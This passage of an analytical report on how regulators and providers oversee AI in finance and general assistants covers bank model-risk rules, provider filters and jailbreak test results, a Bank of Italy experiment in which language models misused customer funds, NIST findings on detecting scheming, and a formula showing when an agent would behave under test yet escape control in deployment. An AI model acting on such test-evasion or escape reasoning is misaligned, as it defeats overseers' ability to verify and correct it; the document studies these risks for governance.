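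The guidance also has little force. The agencies state that it contains no enforceable standards and that a bank won't face supervisory criticism for not complying. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk results in a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. They would therefore not criticise a bank just for skipping the back-test on its 2% prediction, but they might act if an error in that prediction led the bank to make dangerous loans.

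In April the agencies planned to ask the public "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report from June, still described the request as planned, and there is no sign that the agencies had issued it by the end of November 2026. The FDIC has issued a different request about how it examines banks' information technology. That request lists agentic AI among the emerging technologies that create new threats, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

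### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC has partly filled the gap. On 4 November 2026 it announced a framework for its examiners in a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses the federal government's new term for AI. Under the framework, which mainly covers generative and agentic systems, controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow (OCC, 2026). A simple agent that can start a payment may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

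Examiners can use an illustrative four-tier risk scale. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC puts real-time credit decisions in the top tier, and assisted underwriting and customer messages initiated by an agent in the second. The score's factors include how serious and reversible a decision is, how much autonomy the system has and how sensitive its data are. These describe the job more than the model, so two loan assistants with the same job could get the same score even if one pushed larger loans and the other discouraged them.

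The OCC addresses conduct that a back-test would miss. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that a bank may define an agent's purpose in testable terms and treat anything outside that purpose as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. The law firm gives the example of a customer service agent that may answer questions about accounts but not waive fees. The bank could record a failure even if the agent waived a fee for a customer who deserved it. This is a sensible way to enforce limits on an agent's authority, and the bank doesn't need to know why the agent waived the fee.

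The OCC also recognises that validating a generative system once may not be enough, because its output varies and the vendor may change the model, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). A system can cause harm while running without technical faults. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* describes safeguards that include limits on how fast an agent can act, restricted permissions and ways to suspend it. Clicking an approval button is not meaningful oversight, so anyone who supervises an agent needs the expertise, information and authority to stop it.

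A loan assistant that encouraged people to borrow more could still be acting within its purpose. The OCC treats false statements about fees and rates as a compliance risk, but the assistant could be pushy while stating both accurately. The framework also creates no new requirements, and Steptoe reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

Supervisors' questions to banks have a similar focus. According to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve have asked what prevents agents from exceeding their authority, whether people still take part in key decisions and how banks can shut an agent down. These priorities are reasonable in a year when OpenAI's agents broke into another company. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, now have their own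 questions, documents and risk tiers for examining AI, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

### Britain and Singapore

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its principles for model risk in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. The statement applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. Its principles cover classification, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the remaining risk.

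The British rules define a model to include systems with qualitative outputs, whereas the American agencies' definition requires quantitative estimates. The British rules also have no exemption for generative AI, so a bank would find it hard to argue that a loan assistant was outside them just because it produced text. The bank must also make a senior manager responsible for its overall management of model risk.

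In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, covering generative AI and agents. A firm would keep an inventory of its AI and rate each use by its potential impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. These criteria resemble materiality and inherent risk in SR 26-2.

Under both approaches, the bank would include the assistant in its validation process, where someone might at least ask how it talks to applicants. But the bank would still judge systems mainly by their performance and the controls around them.

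### Why bankers face a test of integrity

Financial supervisors treat people differently from models. In Britain, a regulator must approve a bank's most senior managers before they start, and considers their honesty, integrity and reputation as well as their competence and financial soundness. The bank must certify each year that staff in certain other important roles are fit and proper. Singapore applies much the same criteria.

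In the United States, someone convicted of a crime of dishonesty generally needs the FDIC's consent to work at an insured bank. When a troubled bank appoints a director or senior executive, its regulator can object on grounds of competence, experience, character or integrity.

Assessors study character less directly in these tests than the wording suggests. They look at convictions, disciplinary findings and references from earlier employers, and at whether the candidate was candid with them. All of this is evidence about behaviour, as in a back-test, but assessors use it to predict what the candidate will do with discretion over other people's money, including in situations the job description doesn't cover. Finance therefore already has a form of value assessment for people, based on their past conduct.

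Supervisors have little reason to apply such a test to a scoring formula, which gives the same score for the same inputs and has no discretion to abuse. But they can't wait for results when judging people, because a dishonest treasurer may produce excellent figures for years before someone discovers that the money is missing.

An agent with a treasurer's powers would pose a similar problem, but there are arguments for treating it differently. The bank can restrict an agent's permissions and record its every action more easily than it could an executive's. Approving a person also establishes who will answer for what happens, and the threat of a fine or a ban deters people. A named manager can take responsibility for an agent, however the law treats agents without intentions. In practice, a finding about a model's dispositions might also no longer hold after the vendor's next update.

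These are good arguments for keeping a person accountable and tightly restricting the agent, but weaker reasons not to examine its dispositions. A manager who answers for an agent has as much reason to learn its tendencies as to ask for references before hiring a deputy. Permissions become less protective as the bank gives the agent more to do, since each new power adds something it could do badly without breaking a rule. If updates can change the agent's dispositions, the bank should repeat the tests after each one.

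A dishonest executive usually harms one bank, but a tendency in a widely used model could appear at every bank that relies on it. The banks' mistakes would then be correlated, like defaults in a recession. SR 26-2 advises banks to consider common assumptions and dependencies when they add up their model risk, but it excludes the models for which this problem may be greatest.

The difference in treatment seems justified for scoring formulas and for assistants that decide almost nothing, but it is hard to defend for an agent that handles customers' money with little supervision. Testers can also put such an agent through the same temptation a thousand times, changing one detail each time, which they cannot do with a job candidate.

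### An experiment with customers' money

Researchers at the Bank of Italy did something similar with language models in *Chat Bankman-Fried* (Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues, 2024). The title refers to Sam Bankman-Fried, whom an American jury convicted of fraud in 2023 after billions of dollars of customers' money went missing from his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. The researchers asked models from several developers to act as the chief executive of a financial firm that owed a debt, and recorded whether each model would misuse customers' assets to repay it.

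After a baseline version of the scenario, they varied the executive's preferences, incentives and constraints, such as aversion to risk, expected profit and the strictness of regulation. They estimated the effect of each change with a logistic regression. If q is the probability that a model misuses the money, the general form is

ln(q/(1 − q)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x indicates whether a change is present, and its β shows how strongly that change affects the model's choice. β₀ reflects what the model does in the baseline scenario. Suppose a model misuses the money in 20% of baseline runs, which is odds of 1 to 4. A change that triples the odds would raise the rate to about 43%.

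The models made widely different choices in the same baseline scenario. Risk aversion, expected profit and regulation affected those choices in the directions economic theory predicts, but the size of the effects varied from model to model. Back-testing their financial forecasts would not have revealed these differences.

The effect of regulation matters particularly for a fit-and-proper test. A model that leaves customers' money alone only when the rules are strict resembles an executive who is honest only when she might be caught. A bank might accept such a model as an agent it watches closely, but the model's good behaviour under strict rules would be a poor reason to reduce supervision. An assessor can tell this pattern from steadier honesty by varying the strictness of the rules and seeing whether the model's answer changes.

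The experiment is weaker evidence about what a model would do with real accounts. The researchers told the models to play a character, and some models may have treated the scenario as fiction or recognised it as a test. A written choice also differs from a transfer an agent makes halfway through a long task. The researchers point to a trade-off between generality and cost, since a detailed scenario covers only one kind of temptation. A model that refused to misuse deposits could still recommend unsuitable loans.

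The models also dated from 2024, several generations behind what a bank would use now, so their individual scores are mainly of historical interest. *FinSafetyBench* (2026) is a more recent, bilingual benchmark of safety and compliance in financial scenarios, built around harmful instructions. It helps show whether a model will go along with a customer or employee who wants to do something wrong. The Bank of Italy tested what a model would do under financial pressure when it had a choice, so a good result on one test wouldn't guarantee a good result on the other.

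Dispositions can also change when a developer retrains a model for other reasons. *AI as Decision-Maker* (2024) used a series of economic tasks to measure language models' attitudes to risk before and after alignment training, which adjusts a model to follow ethical standards. The models' risk preferences varied, and the training changed them considerably. A vendor that retrained its model to be more ethical could therefore change how readily a bank's loan assistant recommends borrowing, without affecting the accuracy of the scoring formula behind it.

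## Filters, usage policies and monitoring around a general assistant

Banks and device makers validate a system for a stated purpose, but a general assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT has no single purpose. People use the same model for homework, contracts and software, and no test set covers everything they might ask. Providers therefore rely heavily on controls around the model: a policy on what customers may use it for, filters that check requests and replies in real time, and monitoring for misuse afterwards.

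*Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI chips, reviews how Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI screen their traffic and finds that openly available filters follow the same pattern. Anthropic publishes enough detail to follow one request through its screening layers, although it measured most of the performance figures itself.

### From the usage policy to a suspension

Suppose a pharmacology student on a tutoring website asks how snake venom lowers blood pressure. The website runs on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with unusually strict filters. Scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril from research on venom, and the student's question is innocent, but it is also about a toxin.

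The usage policy comes first. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that staff consider five kinds of harm (physical, psychological, economic, societal and harm to individual autonomy) and ask outside experts to test the policy with difficult prompts. The policy determines what the later layers look for. It restricts customers, not the model, so the student wouldn't break any rule if the assistant gave her slanted advice.

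Automated checks then screen the request for offensive cybersecurity, biology, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*. In the design that Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes, the check that needs the least compute is a probe, a small program that uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. Providers therefore already use evidence from a model's internals every day, though they use it to spot dangerous topics and not to learn what the model favours.

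These checks have access to the conversation but to little information about the person. The tutoring website can choose whether to send Anthropic an identifier for each user, according to Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools*. Even with an identifier, the checks can do little to distinguish a student from a poisoner who types the same words.

If the request passes, the model writes its reply. Its training makes it decline some requests, and Anthropic can add instructions in real time if a filter detects likely spam, for example. Within what the filters allow, the model's dispositions influence how much detail the student gets and whether the reply includes a warning.

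An output filter reads the reply together with the request, because a reply can look harmless on its own. Anthropic can block an exchange before the reply starts or partway through. With Fable 5, a blocked request can go to a less capable model instead of ending in a refusal. After a backlash, Anthropic agreed to tell users about these switches (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, 2026).

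Logs add another layer of monitoring, because some misuse shows only across many requests. For this reason, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period for its most capable models. Staff can't read the conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can read those that an automated system flags. Under agreements with some business customers, Anthropic generally stores no conversations, but it still keeps the filters' results.

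Many companies in regulated industries found the 30-day rule hard to accept. In September 2026 Anthropic announced an alternative that lets eligible customers store the logs themselves (*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*). Automated systems still search for patterns, but the customer's staff review what the systems find. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that OpenAI had announced a comparable system a month earlier. Such a system should help a bank discover that a thief is using an employee's password, but it is less likely to stop misuse that the customer's managers approve of.

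Anthropic summarises many interactions and searches the summaries for accounts whose activity looks suspicious only in aggregate, such as those running automated influence operations. Reviewers can learn what a user keeps asking for, but not necessarily what the user does with the replies.

The last step is to ban the account. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, more than twice the 690,000 that Anthropic (2025) reported for the first half. It received 52,000 appeals in the later period and reversed 1,700 bans, about 3% of the number of appeals. This percentage doesn't measure how often bans were mistaken, because most banned users never appealed and Anthropic judged the appeals itself. The number of bans can also include some unrelated to harmful requests, such as bans for using Claude from an unsupported region.

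### How well the filters work

Anthropic tested its first generation of these filters on 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% of the time with them. The filters increased compute use by 23.7%. They also raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes as not statistically significant.

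The next generation required only about 1% extra computing. Over a month of real traffic, it refused 0.05% of harmless requests. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on about 198,000 attempts to defeat it and found one serious vulnerability. This is a strong result, but like any security test, it covers only the attacks the testers tried. Anthropic says no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

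Filters can also affect some users far more than an average suggests. Tech Jack Solutions reports Anthropic's early figure that Fable 5's filters diverted requests in fewer than 5% of sessions, but points out that users can learn little from this figure if their own questions are the kind that trigger the filters. At launch the filters blocked almost all biology, so a biologist could have found the model nearly useless for her work while most other users noticed nothing.

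The filters also affected outside tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56% when its safeguards were active. Anyone who relies on such a test needs to know whether the filters were on, because a score with them partly measures the filters, and a score without them describes a version the public can't use.

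Tightening a filter can also make it flag more harmless requests. After Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new filter blocks the researchers' method in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests.

### Ten million requests a day

A filter that rarely makes mistakes can still block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. In a hypothetical example, an assistant receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest would block 950 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones a day.

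| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Blocked | 950 | 49,995 |
| Allowed | 50 | 9,949,005 |

Only 950 of the about 51,000 requests the filter blocks, or 1.9%, are harmful. If 1 request in 100 were harmful, about two-thirds of the blocked requests would be harmful. Sepsis alerts also produce many false alarms, though the problem is milder.

Checking in stages improves the result. Suppose a cheap first check flags 98% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, without blocking any. It passes on 980 harmful and about 500,000 harmless requests. A slower, more accurate check then blocks 97% of the harmful requests that reach it and 1% of the harmless ones. If t₁ and t₂ are the two checks' rates for harmful requests, and f₁ and f₂ their rates for harmless ones, then

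share of harmful requests blocked = t₁ × t₂ = 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 95%

share of harmless requests blocked = f₁ × f₂ = 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05%

The two checks together still stop about 950 harmful requests but block only about 5,000 harmless ones instead of 50,000, so about one in six blocked requests is now actually harmful.

The more compute-intensive check also runs on only 5% of the traffic. If it takes a fifth as much compute as writing a reply, it adds about 1% to the total. These assumptions are close to Anthropic's system, whose first stage flags about 5.5% of exchanges, according to United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on filters for Google's Gemini models, traces the idea of checking in stages to object-detection research from 2001, in which a first layer that needed little compute rejected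 most negative examples.

The calculation is somewhat optimistic because f₂ applies only to requests that the first check has flagged. Many of these will be difficult cases, such as the venom question, so a check that wrongly blocks 1% of ordinary requests will probably wrongly block a larger share of them. The 20 harmful requests that the first check misses never reach the second, a limit that *Exstill* also notes.

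Designers have reason to make the first check flag generously, since a flag only leads to a closer look. How generously it can flag depends on how much delay is acceptable. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested a toxic-language filter that passed uncertain cases to a slower stage. The filter took 59 milliseconds when it passed on cases with scores between 0.10 and 0.20. Widening the range to 0 to 0.30 sent most cases to the slower stage and raised the time to 75 milliseconds.

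### Harms a filter can and can't recognise

Filters work best on content that is harmful wherever it appears and recognisable in a single exchange. Known images of child abuse are the clearest example. Anthropic compares codes computed from uploaded images with databases of codes from known abuse images, so nobody has to judge what the picture means. Malware and detailed weapons instructions require more judgement, but a filter can learn to recognise many of them from examples.

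Harm spread over many replies is much harder to detect than harm in a single reply. If a bank's assistant encourages every applicant to borrow slightly more, each message may read like ordinary customer service. A single flattering reply also looks harmless, so a content filter would have been little use against the April 2025 ChatGPT update, which made the model flatter users. Someone who compared thousands of conversations could find the pattern, but only if they knew what to count.

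Omissions give a filter even less to detect. When the assistant fails to mention a cheaper loan, every sentence in its reply can be true and polite. A filter would need the bank's list of products and a rule about which ones to mention to detect the omission. It would then be comparing the reply with a standard for good advice, which is a much bigger task than detecting forbidden content.

Advice can also be slanted without containing a false statement. Before launch, Anthropic tests Claude for political bias by giving it prompts from opposing viewpoints and comparing the replies for factual accuracy, thoroughness and consistency. This amounts to an assessment of Claude's values. A filter that checks one conversation at a time can't make this comparison, because it has only one of the replies.

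The harm in some requests depends on circumstances outside the conversation. Someone who asks for weaknesses in a piece of software may be its owner or an attacker. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. When an agent has access to live systems, the same command to delete a database may be routine maintenance or a disaster.

Some monitoring now covers the model's conduct as well as the user's. OpenAI checks for misalignment, roughly behaviour that departs from what people intended, whenever customers' versions of its GPT-6 Astra model use tools. *Exstill* notes that, according to OpenAI, these checks require significant computing power. This monitoring comes closer to assessing the model's values than a content filter does, but it detects bad conduct only after it has begun.

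### The values in the filter

A filter applies its developers' view of what is harmful. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an openly available filter whose developers wrote a detailed "constitution", a set of rules that pairs harmful content with similar harmless content. In use, the filter returns only a verdict of safe or unsafe and the most relevant policy category. A company that installs it adopts those rules, even if it would have classified some content differently.

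Anthropic's changes to Fable 5's biology filter show the effect of the rules. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the filter's constitution to allow more harmless uses, asked experts for comments and retrained the filter. In its tests, biology-related diversions fell by about 85%. The new rules allow educational questions but still divert toxicology, so the student's question about venom could be allowed or diverted.

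Anthropic also sets its filters to block some requests that it believes are probably harmless, as a safety margin. This is reasonable when a single missed request could help somebody build a biological weapon. A hospital makes the same trade-off between missed cases and false alarms when it sets a sepsis alert, but here one company makes it for users all over the world. The safety margin also makes published rates of wrongful refusal harder to interpret, because whether a refusal counts as wrongful depends on where the provider meant to draw the line.

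Many of these filters are themselves language models, and Anthropic's are versions of Claude. Their rules can't cover every request, so a filter's own dispositions also influence what it blocks. *BioFirewall* (2026) provides some evidence of how much these dispositions can differ. Three Claude models had to screen biological sequences, some of which coded for toxins.

| Model | Refused to assess toxin sequences | Refused to assess harmless sequences |
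|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 7% |

Haiku assessed every sequence and objected to only one, which was harmless but contained invalid codes. The other two models refused most of the toxins, but a refusal doesn't show that the model detected a hazard. Counting refusals as detections raises the measured detection rate roughly tenfold, so a buyer who saw only the higher figure could easily mistake a cautious model for an accurate one.

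Those who argue that safety is a property of the deployment and not the model rely on layers like these, so they also need assurance that the filter works. This is easier to get for a filter than for the assistant, because a filter has a narrow task and testers can run it on thousands of labelled examples. Someone still has to decide which examples to label as harmful. Anthropic found that its probe and its separate classifier tend to catch different things, which reduces the risk that both miss the same thing.

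### What practitioners told NIST about monitoring

Monitoring is supposed to catch what filters and earlier tests miss. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025 with people from government, industry, universities and civil society. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements and extracts from the papers by theme.

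The report puts attendance at over 250, although its figures for the three workshops add up to 216. It collects what practitioners find difficult and doesn't measure how often monitoring fails. Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories, which would apply to the tutoring website roughly as follows.

| Category | NIST's question | Example for the tutoring website |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Are explanations still correct after an update? |
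| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | How often do replies fail to load? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Do students understand the answers? |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | How many attempts to get round the filters succeed? |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant regulations and directives? | Does the website obey privacy law and the usage policy? |
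| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do students learn more over a year? |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest this could mean that researchers have neglected the topic. Participants asked, for example, how to monitor sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. The field also lacks agreed measures of benefit for large-scale impacts, and incident reports may miss harm spread over thousands of people and too small to notice in any one of them.

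The most general gap is in methods. Participants said that they had no trusted standards, often didn't know what to measure, and had no plan for handling anomalies. The correct answers needed to check a system's outputs are often late, expensive or unavailable. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but the tutoring website's operator may never learn whether an explanation misled someone.

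A developer may not know how people use its model unless the businesses that deploy it share what they learn, which privacy law or contracts can prevent. Those businesses have little access to the model's training data or internals. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams had to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. Most companies that deploy a model, and most regulators, also lack such samples.

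Organisations also struggle to hire and train people who can do this work, and one participant warned that organisations without them risk blind spots and overconfidence. Even trained reviewers may not be able to keep up with the speed and complexity of the systems. Using a language model as the reviewer is cheaper, but someone has to check its judgements.

Rao and colleagues treat deceptive behaviour as a security monitoring problem, and NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the findings, describes methods for detecting it as underexplored. One sample question in the security category is whether a model has a high propensity for scheming, or covertly pursuing its own goals. This is a question about the system's values, and practitioners arrived at it through ordinary security work. Ordinary logs may not be enough to answer it, because a model may recognise monitoring just as it may recognise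 a test. If it assumes that someone always reads the logs, they contain no record of what it does when it thinks nobody is watching.

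## Does a regulator need to know what a system values?

The regimes described so far mostly do not consider a system's values, and several scholars think this is right. Some point out that courts can hold companies responsible without finding an intention in the machine, and others note that safety depends on where and how people use a model. There are also doubts about whether anyone can measure a model's values, and whether a government should judge them even if someone could.

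### Liability without intentions

Many legal rules depend on what somebody meant. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for a senator, nobody may have had that state of mind, and the company could escape liability. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that courts should judge the people who design, train, host and use such programs. They write that the programs, or "at least the ones we currently have", have no intentions in the human sense.

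Ayres and Balkin take two methods from existing law. A court can ascribe an intention to a program by presuming that it intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. It can also compare conduct with an objective standard, such as reasonable care, regardless of what anyone was thinking. Judges already do both with people, whose thoughts are hard to know, and with corporations, which may have no single intention. A company couldn't reduce its duties by replacing an employee with a program. If it used AI to act as a fiduciary, someone legally bound to put a client's interests first, it would still owe that client the highest standard of care.

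To protect liberty, the law sometimes requires proof of a person's state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a man accused of online threats understood that he was frightening people, because a looser rule might deter others from lawful speech. Ayres and Balkin see no such reason to protect a program, which has no political liberty and doesn't censor itself for fear of prosecution.

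They compare the chatbot that invents crimes to a badly designed product, and reject the comparison with a careless journalist. The chatbot's designers would have to choose training data with care, test thoroughly, filter harmful output, fix new problems and warn users, though a warning alone wouldn't excuse a poor design.

This seems right about intentions. A customer whom the bank's loan assistant talked into too much debt shouldn't have to prove that the assistant meant to do it. But a disposition is not an intention, and objective standards can make dispositions matter more. In a well-known test from American negligence law, a company is careless if it skips a precaution whose cost B is lower than the expected harm it would prevent:

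B < p × L

The expected harm is pL, where p is the probability of the harm and L is its size. Suppose a bank could spend $50,000 to test whether its AI assistant pressures borrowers, and testing would let it remove a 2% chance that customers lose $10 million in total. The expected harm is $200,000, which is more than the test costs, so a court could call the bank careless for not testing. The court wouldn't need to know what the assistant values to decide this, though the bank would have had good reason to find out.

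The main problem with liability is that it applies only after the harm is done. A company can't pay more than it owns, so a company with wealth W and a probability p of causing a loss L has an expected payment of p × min(L, W). A company worth $2 billion that runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $100 billion of harm imposes an expected cost of $100 million on others, but can expect to pay only $2 million. If it cares only about money, it won't spend more than $2 million on prevention. Compensation also can't restore lives. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor generally trust markets and ordinary regulation to reduce accidents, but they concede in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that it is "little consolation" that a reckless company will eventually fail if it could destroy civilisation in the process.

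Compulsory insurance would help with losses that insurers can cover. Ayres and Balkin would also rely on rules for design, training and use, not only on lawsuits. For copyright, they suggest requiring companies to take reasonable steps, such as filtering out copied text, before they can claim fair use. A similar rule for agents could require safeguards before launch. Someone would then have to decide which safeguards were reasonable for a given agent, and the agent's tendencies would be relevant to that decision.

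Courts also need someone they can hold responsible. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who points out that non-human legal persons, from Roman associations to Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders whom a court could question or replace. AI agents sometimes act with no identifiable person in that role. Even when many parties could be held responsible, Gardhouse and colleagues warn of a "many hands problem", in which responsibility is split between the companies that build and deploy an agent.

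A developer may also claim that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, because the agent caused it in a new or obscure way. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that accepting this defence would misplace responsibility. That seems fair, since a company that releases an agent it can't predict should expect it to do some things the company didn't anticipate.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would go further and let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under particular legal doctrines, without making the system a legal person. They cite experiments in which agents persisted in their goals and formed strategies. If courts adopted this approach, evidence about a system's dispositions could matter at trial as well as before launch.

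### Defences in the deployment

Suppose a criminal asks a model for an email that tells an accountant to open an attachment before a deadline. The email is ordinary, and the model never sees the malicious attachment. To be sure of never helping with such a fraud, the model would have to refuse to write emails.

Narayanan and Kapoor use this example in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) and argue that, with few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing the context of its use. Even a scrupulously honest model could help a propagandist, who could ask it for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context himself. They cite research that found true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. Good values in the model would not prevent either harm, so the defences have to be elsewhere, such as in email scanners and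 lists of dangerous web addresses.

Their 2025 essay extends this approach to loss of control over AI. Growing capabilities could lead to systems with a lot of power, which could then act against people's interests. Many safety researchers concentrate on making powerful systems want the right things. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop systems from getting that much power, and they borrow methods from engineering and cybersecurity:

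- give a system access only to what its task requires
- stop it automatically when a measurement crosses a safety limit
- make its actions reversible where possible
- have simpler, more reliable systems watch over more capable ones.

They have little confidence in requiring a person to approve every action, because the person tends to start approving actions without checking them, or the company loses out to a less careful competitor.

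They still held this view in 2026, when they argued in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that restricting model releases gains at most a few months, because openly available models soon catch up. They favour helping hospitals, schools and power grids find their own security holes, and screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully.

This case is strong for misuse. But Narayanan and Kapoor state that the 2024 essay is mainly about misuse and applies "less strongly" to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. They also exclude bad legal and medical advice, where they think it makes sense to study the model itself. The danger in the email example comes from the criminal, but there may be no criminal involved if the bank's assistant pushes larger loans on people.

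*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, takes the sensible view that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings. Narayanan and Kapoor also see some use in work on the model. The disagreement is sharper over very capable agents, where AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that control is enough if the system's aims are wrong.

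Controls around an agent have to hold even if the agent tries to get past them, so it would help to know whether it would try. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that governments should prepare for systems that nobody can safely test to find out. They are concerned with long-term planning agents, which choose plans by how well they expect them to serve a goal over a long period. The main example is an agent trained with rewards (reinforcement learning) to pursue long-term goals.

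The lead author explains the reasoning in *Michael K. Cohen on Regulating*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2024. A sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be very good at maximising its reward. Making the reward as secure as possible includes removing anything that might interrupt it, such as people who could switch the agent off. Testers can check whether an agent would do this by giving it a real opportunity, but the agent might take it. They can also fake the opportunity, but an agent that recognises the fake has every reason to behave until it is deployed.

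A simple model shows how little a pass would then prove. Suppose the agent expects a payoff of C from behaving well and G from an attempt to escape control in the real world. It gets nothing if it makes the attempt in a test, because the testers shut it down. If it puts the probability of being in a test at q, an attempt is worth (1 − q) × G, so the agent behaves well whenever

q ≥ 1 − C/G

If escape is worth ten times as much as good behaviour, the agent behaves well as long as it is at least 90% sure of being in a test. A harmless agent would pass the same test, so the testers couldn't tell from the result which kind they had. Some current models already recognise tests, so the assumption isn't far-fetched. Cohen adds that years of fooling less perceptive agents would provide no evidence about agents that see through the trick.

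The formula also suggests that an agent may behave in deployment if it can never rule out that it is being tested. This defence gets harder to maintain as the agent's gain from escaping grows. If escape is worth a thousand times as much to the agent as good behaviour, it has to be 99.9% sure it is in a test before it will behave, and developers would struggle to keep it that suspicious while it does real work.

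There are good reasons to doubt how widely Cohen's argument applies. *Michael Cohen*, a profile on the website of the AI safety organisation LawZero, says that his results hold "subject to several assumptions" and that he now looks for designs that violate them, with some success. One of his proposals is an agent in a sealed room that pursues only the rewards it receives before the door opens, so it has nothing to gain from influencing the world outside. Cohen admits that this would be inconvenient for many businesses. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he co-wrote, proposes an AI that explains data and answers questions without pursuing goals, and could act as a guardrail for agents that do pursue them.

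These designs address the testing problem by settling in advance what a system will pursue, but that is still a decision about its values, even if no one measures them. Cohen would also exempt systems that purely imitate people. Today's language-model agents learn partly by imitation and partly from rewards, so it is unclear how much of his argument applies to them. It doesn't apply to a sepsis score or a loan formula, because neither makes plans.

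### A rule nobody can verify

If a legislature required every loan assistant to have "good values", an inspector would not know what to measure. *The Hopium Wars*, an essay on AI competition, says that researchers still don't understand how to measure or even define a language model's goals. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, find that tests of agents don't separate a system's intelligence from how strongly it pursues its own course, and that tools for measuring the latter are missing.

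*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) examines claims that some models are already scheming, which rest partly on reports of models that bypassed rules or deliberately misled people. Such incidents don't establish why a model acted as it did. A model might bypass a rule because of a stable tendency, because it misunderstood the rule, or because the scenario seemed to invite it. Without an agreed way to tell these causes apart, a regulator could punish the wrong developer.

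A vague rule also invites companies to choose an easy test and pass it. Even a precise rule can fail if they may try as often as they like. Suppose a regulator decides that a loan assistant may push for a larger loan in at most 5 of 100 test conversations. A developer has an assistant that does so 10% of the time, and trains 20 versions without changing this tendency. Each version has a 5.8% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

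1 − (1 − 0.058)²⁰ ≈ 70%

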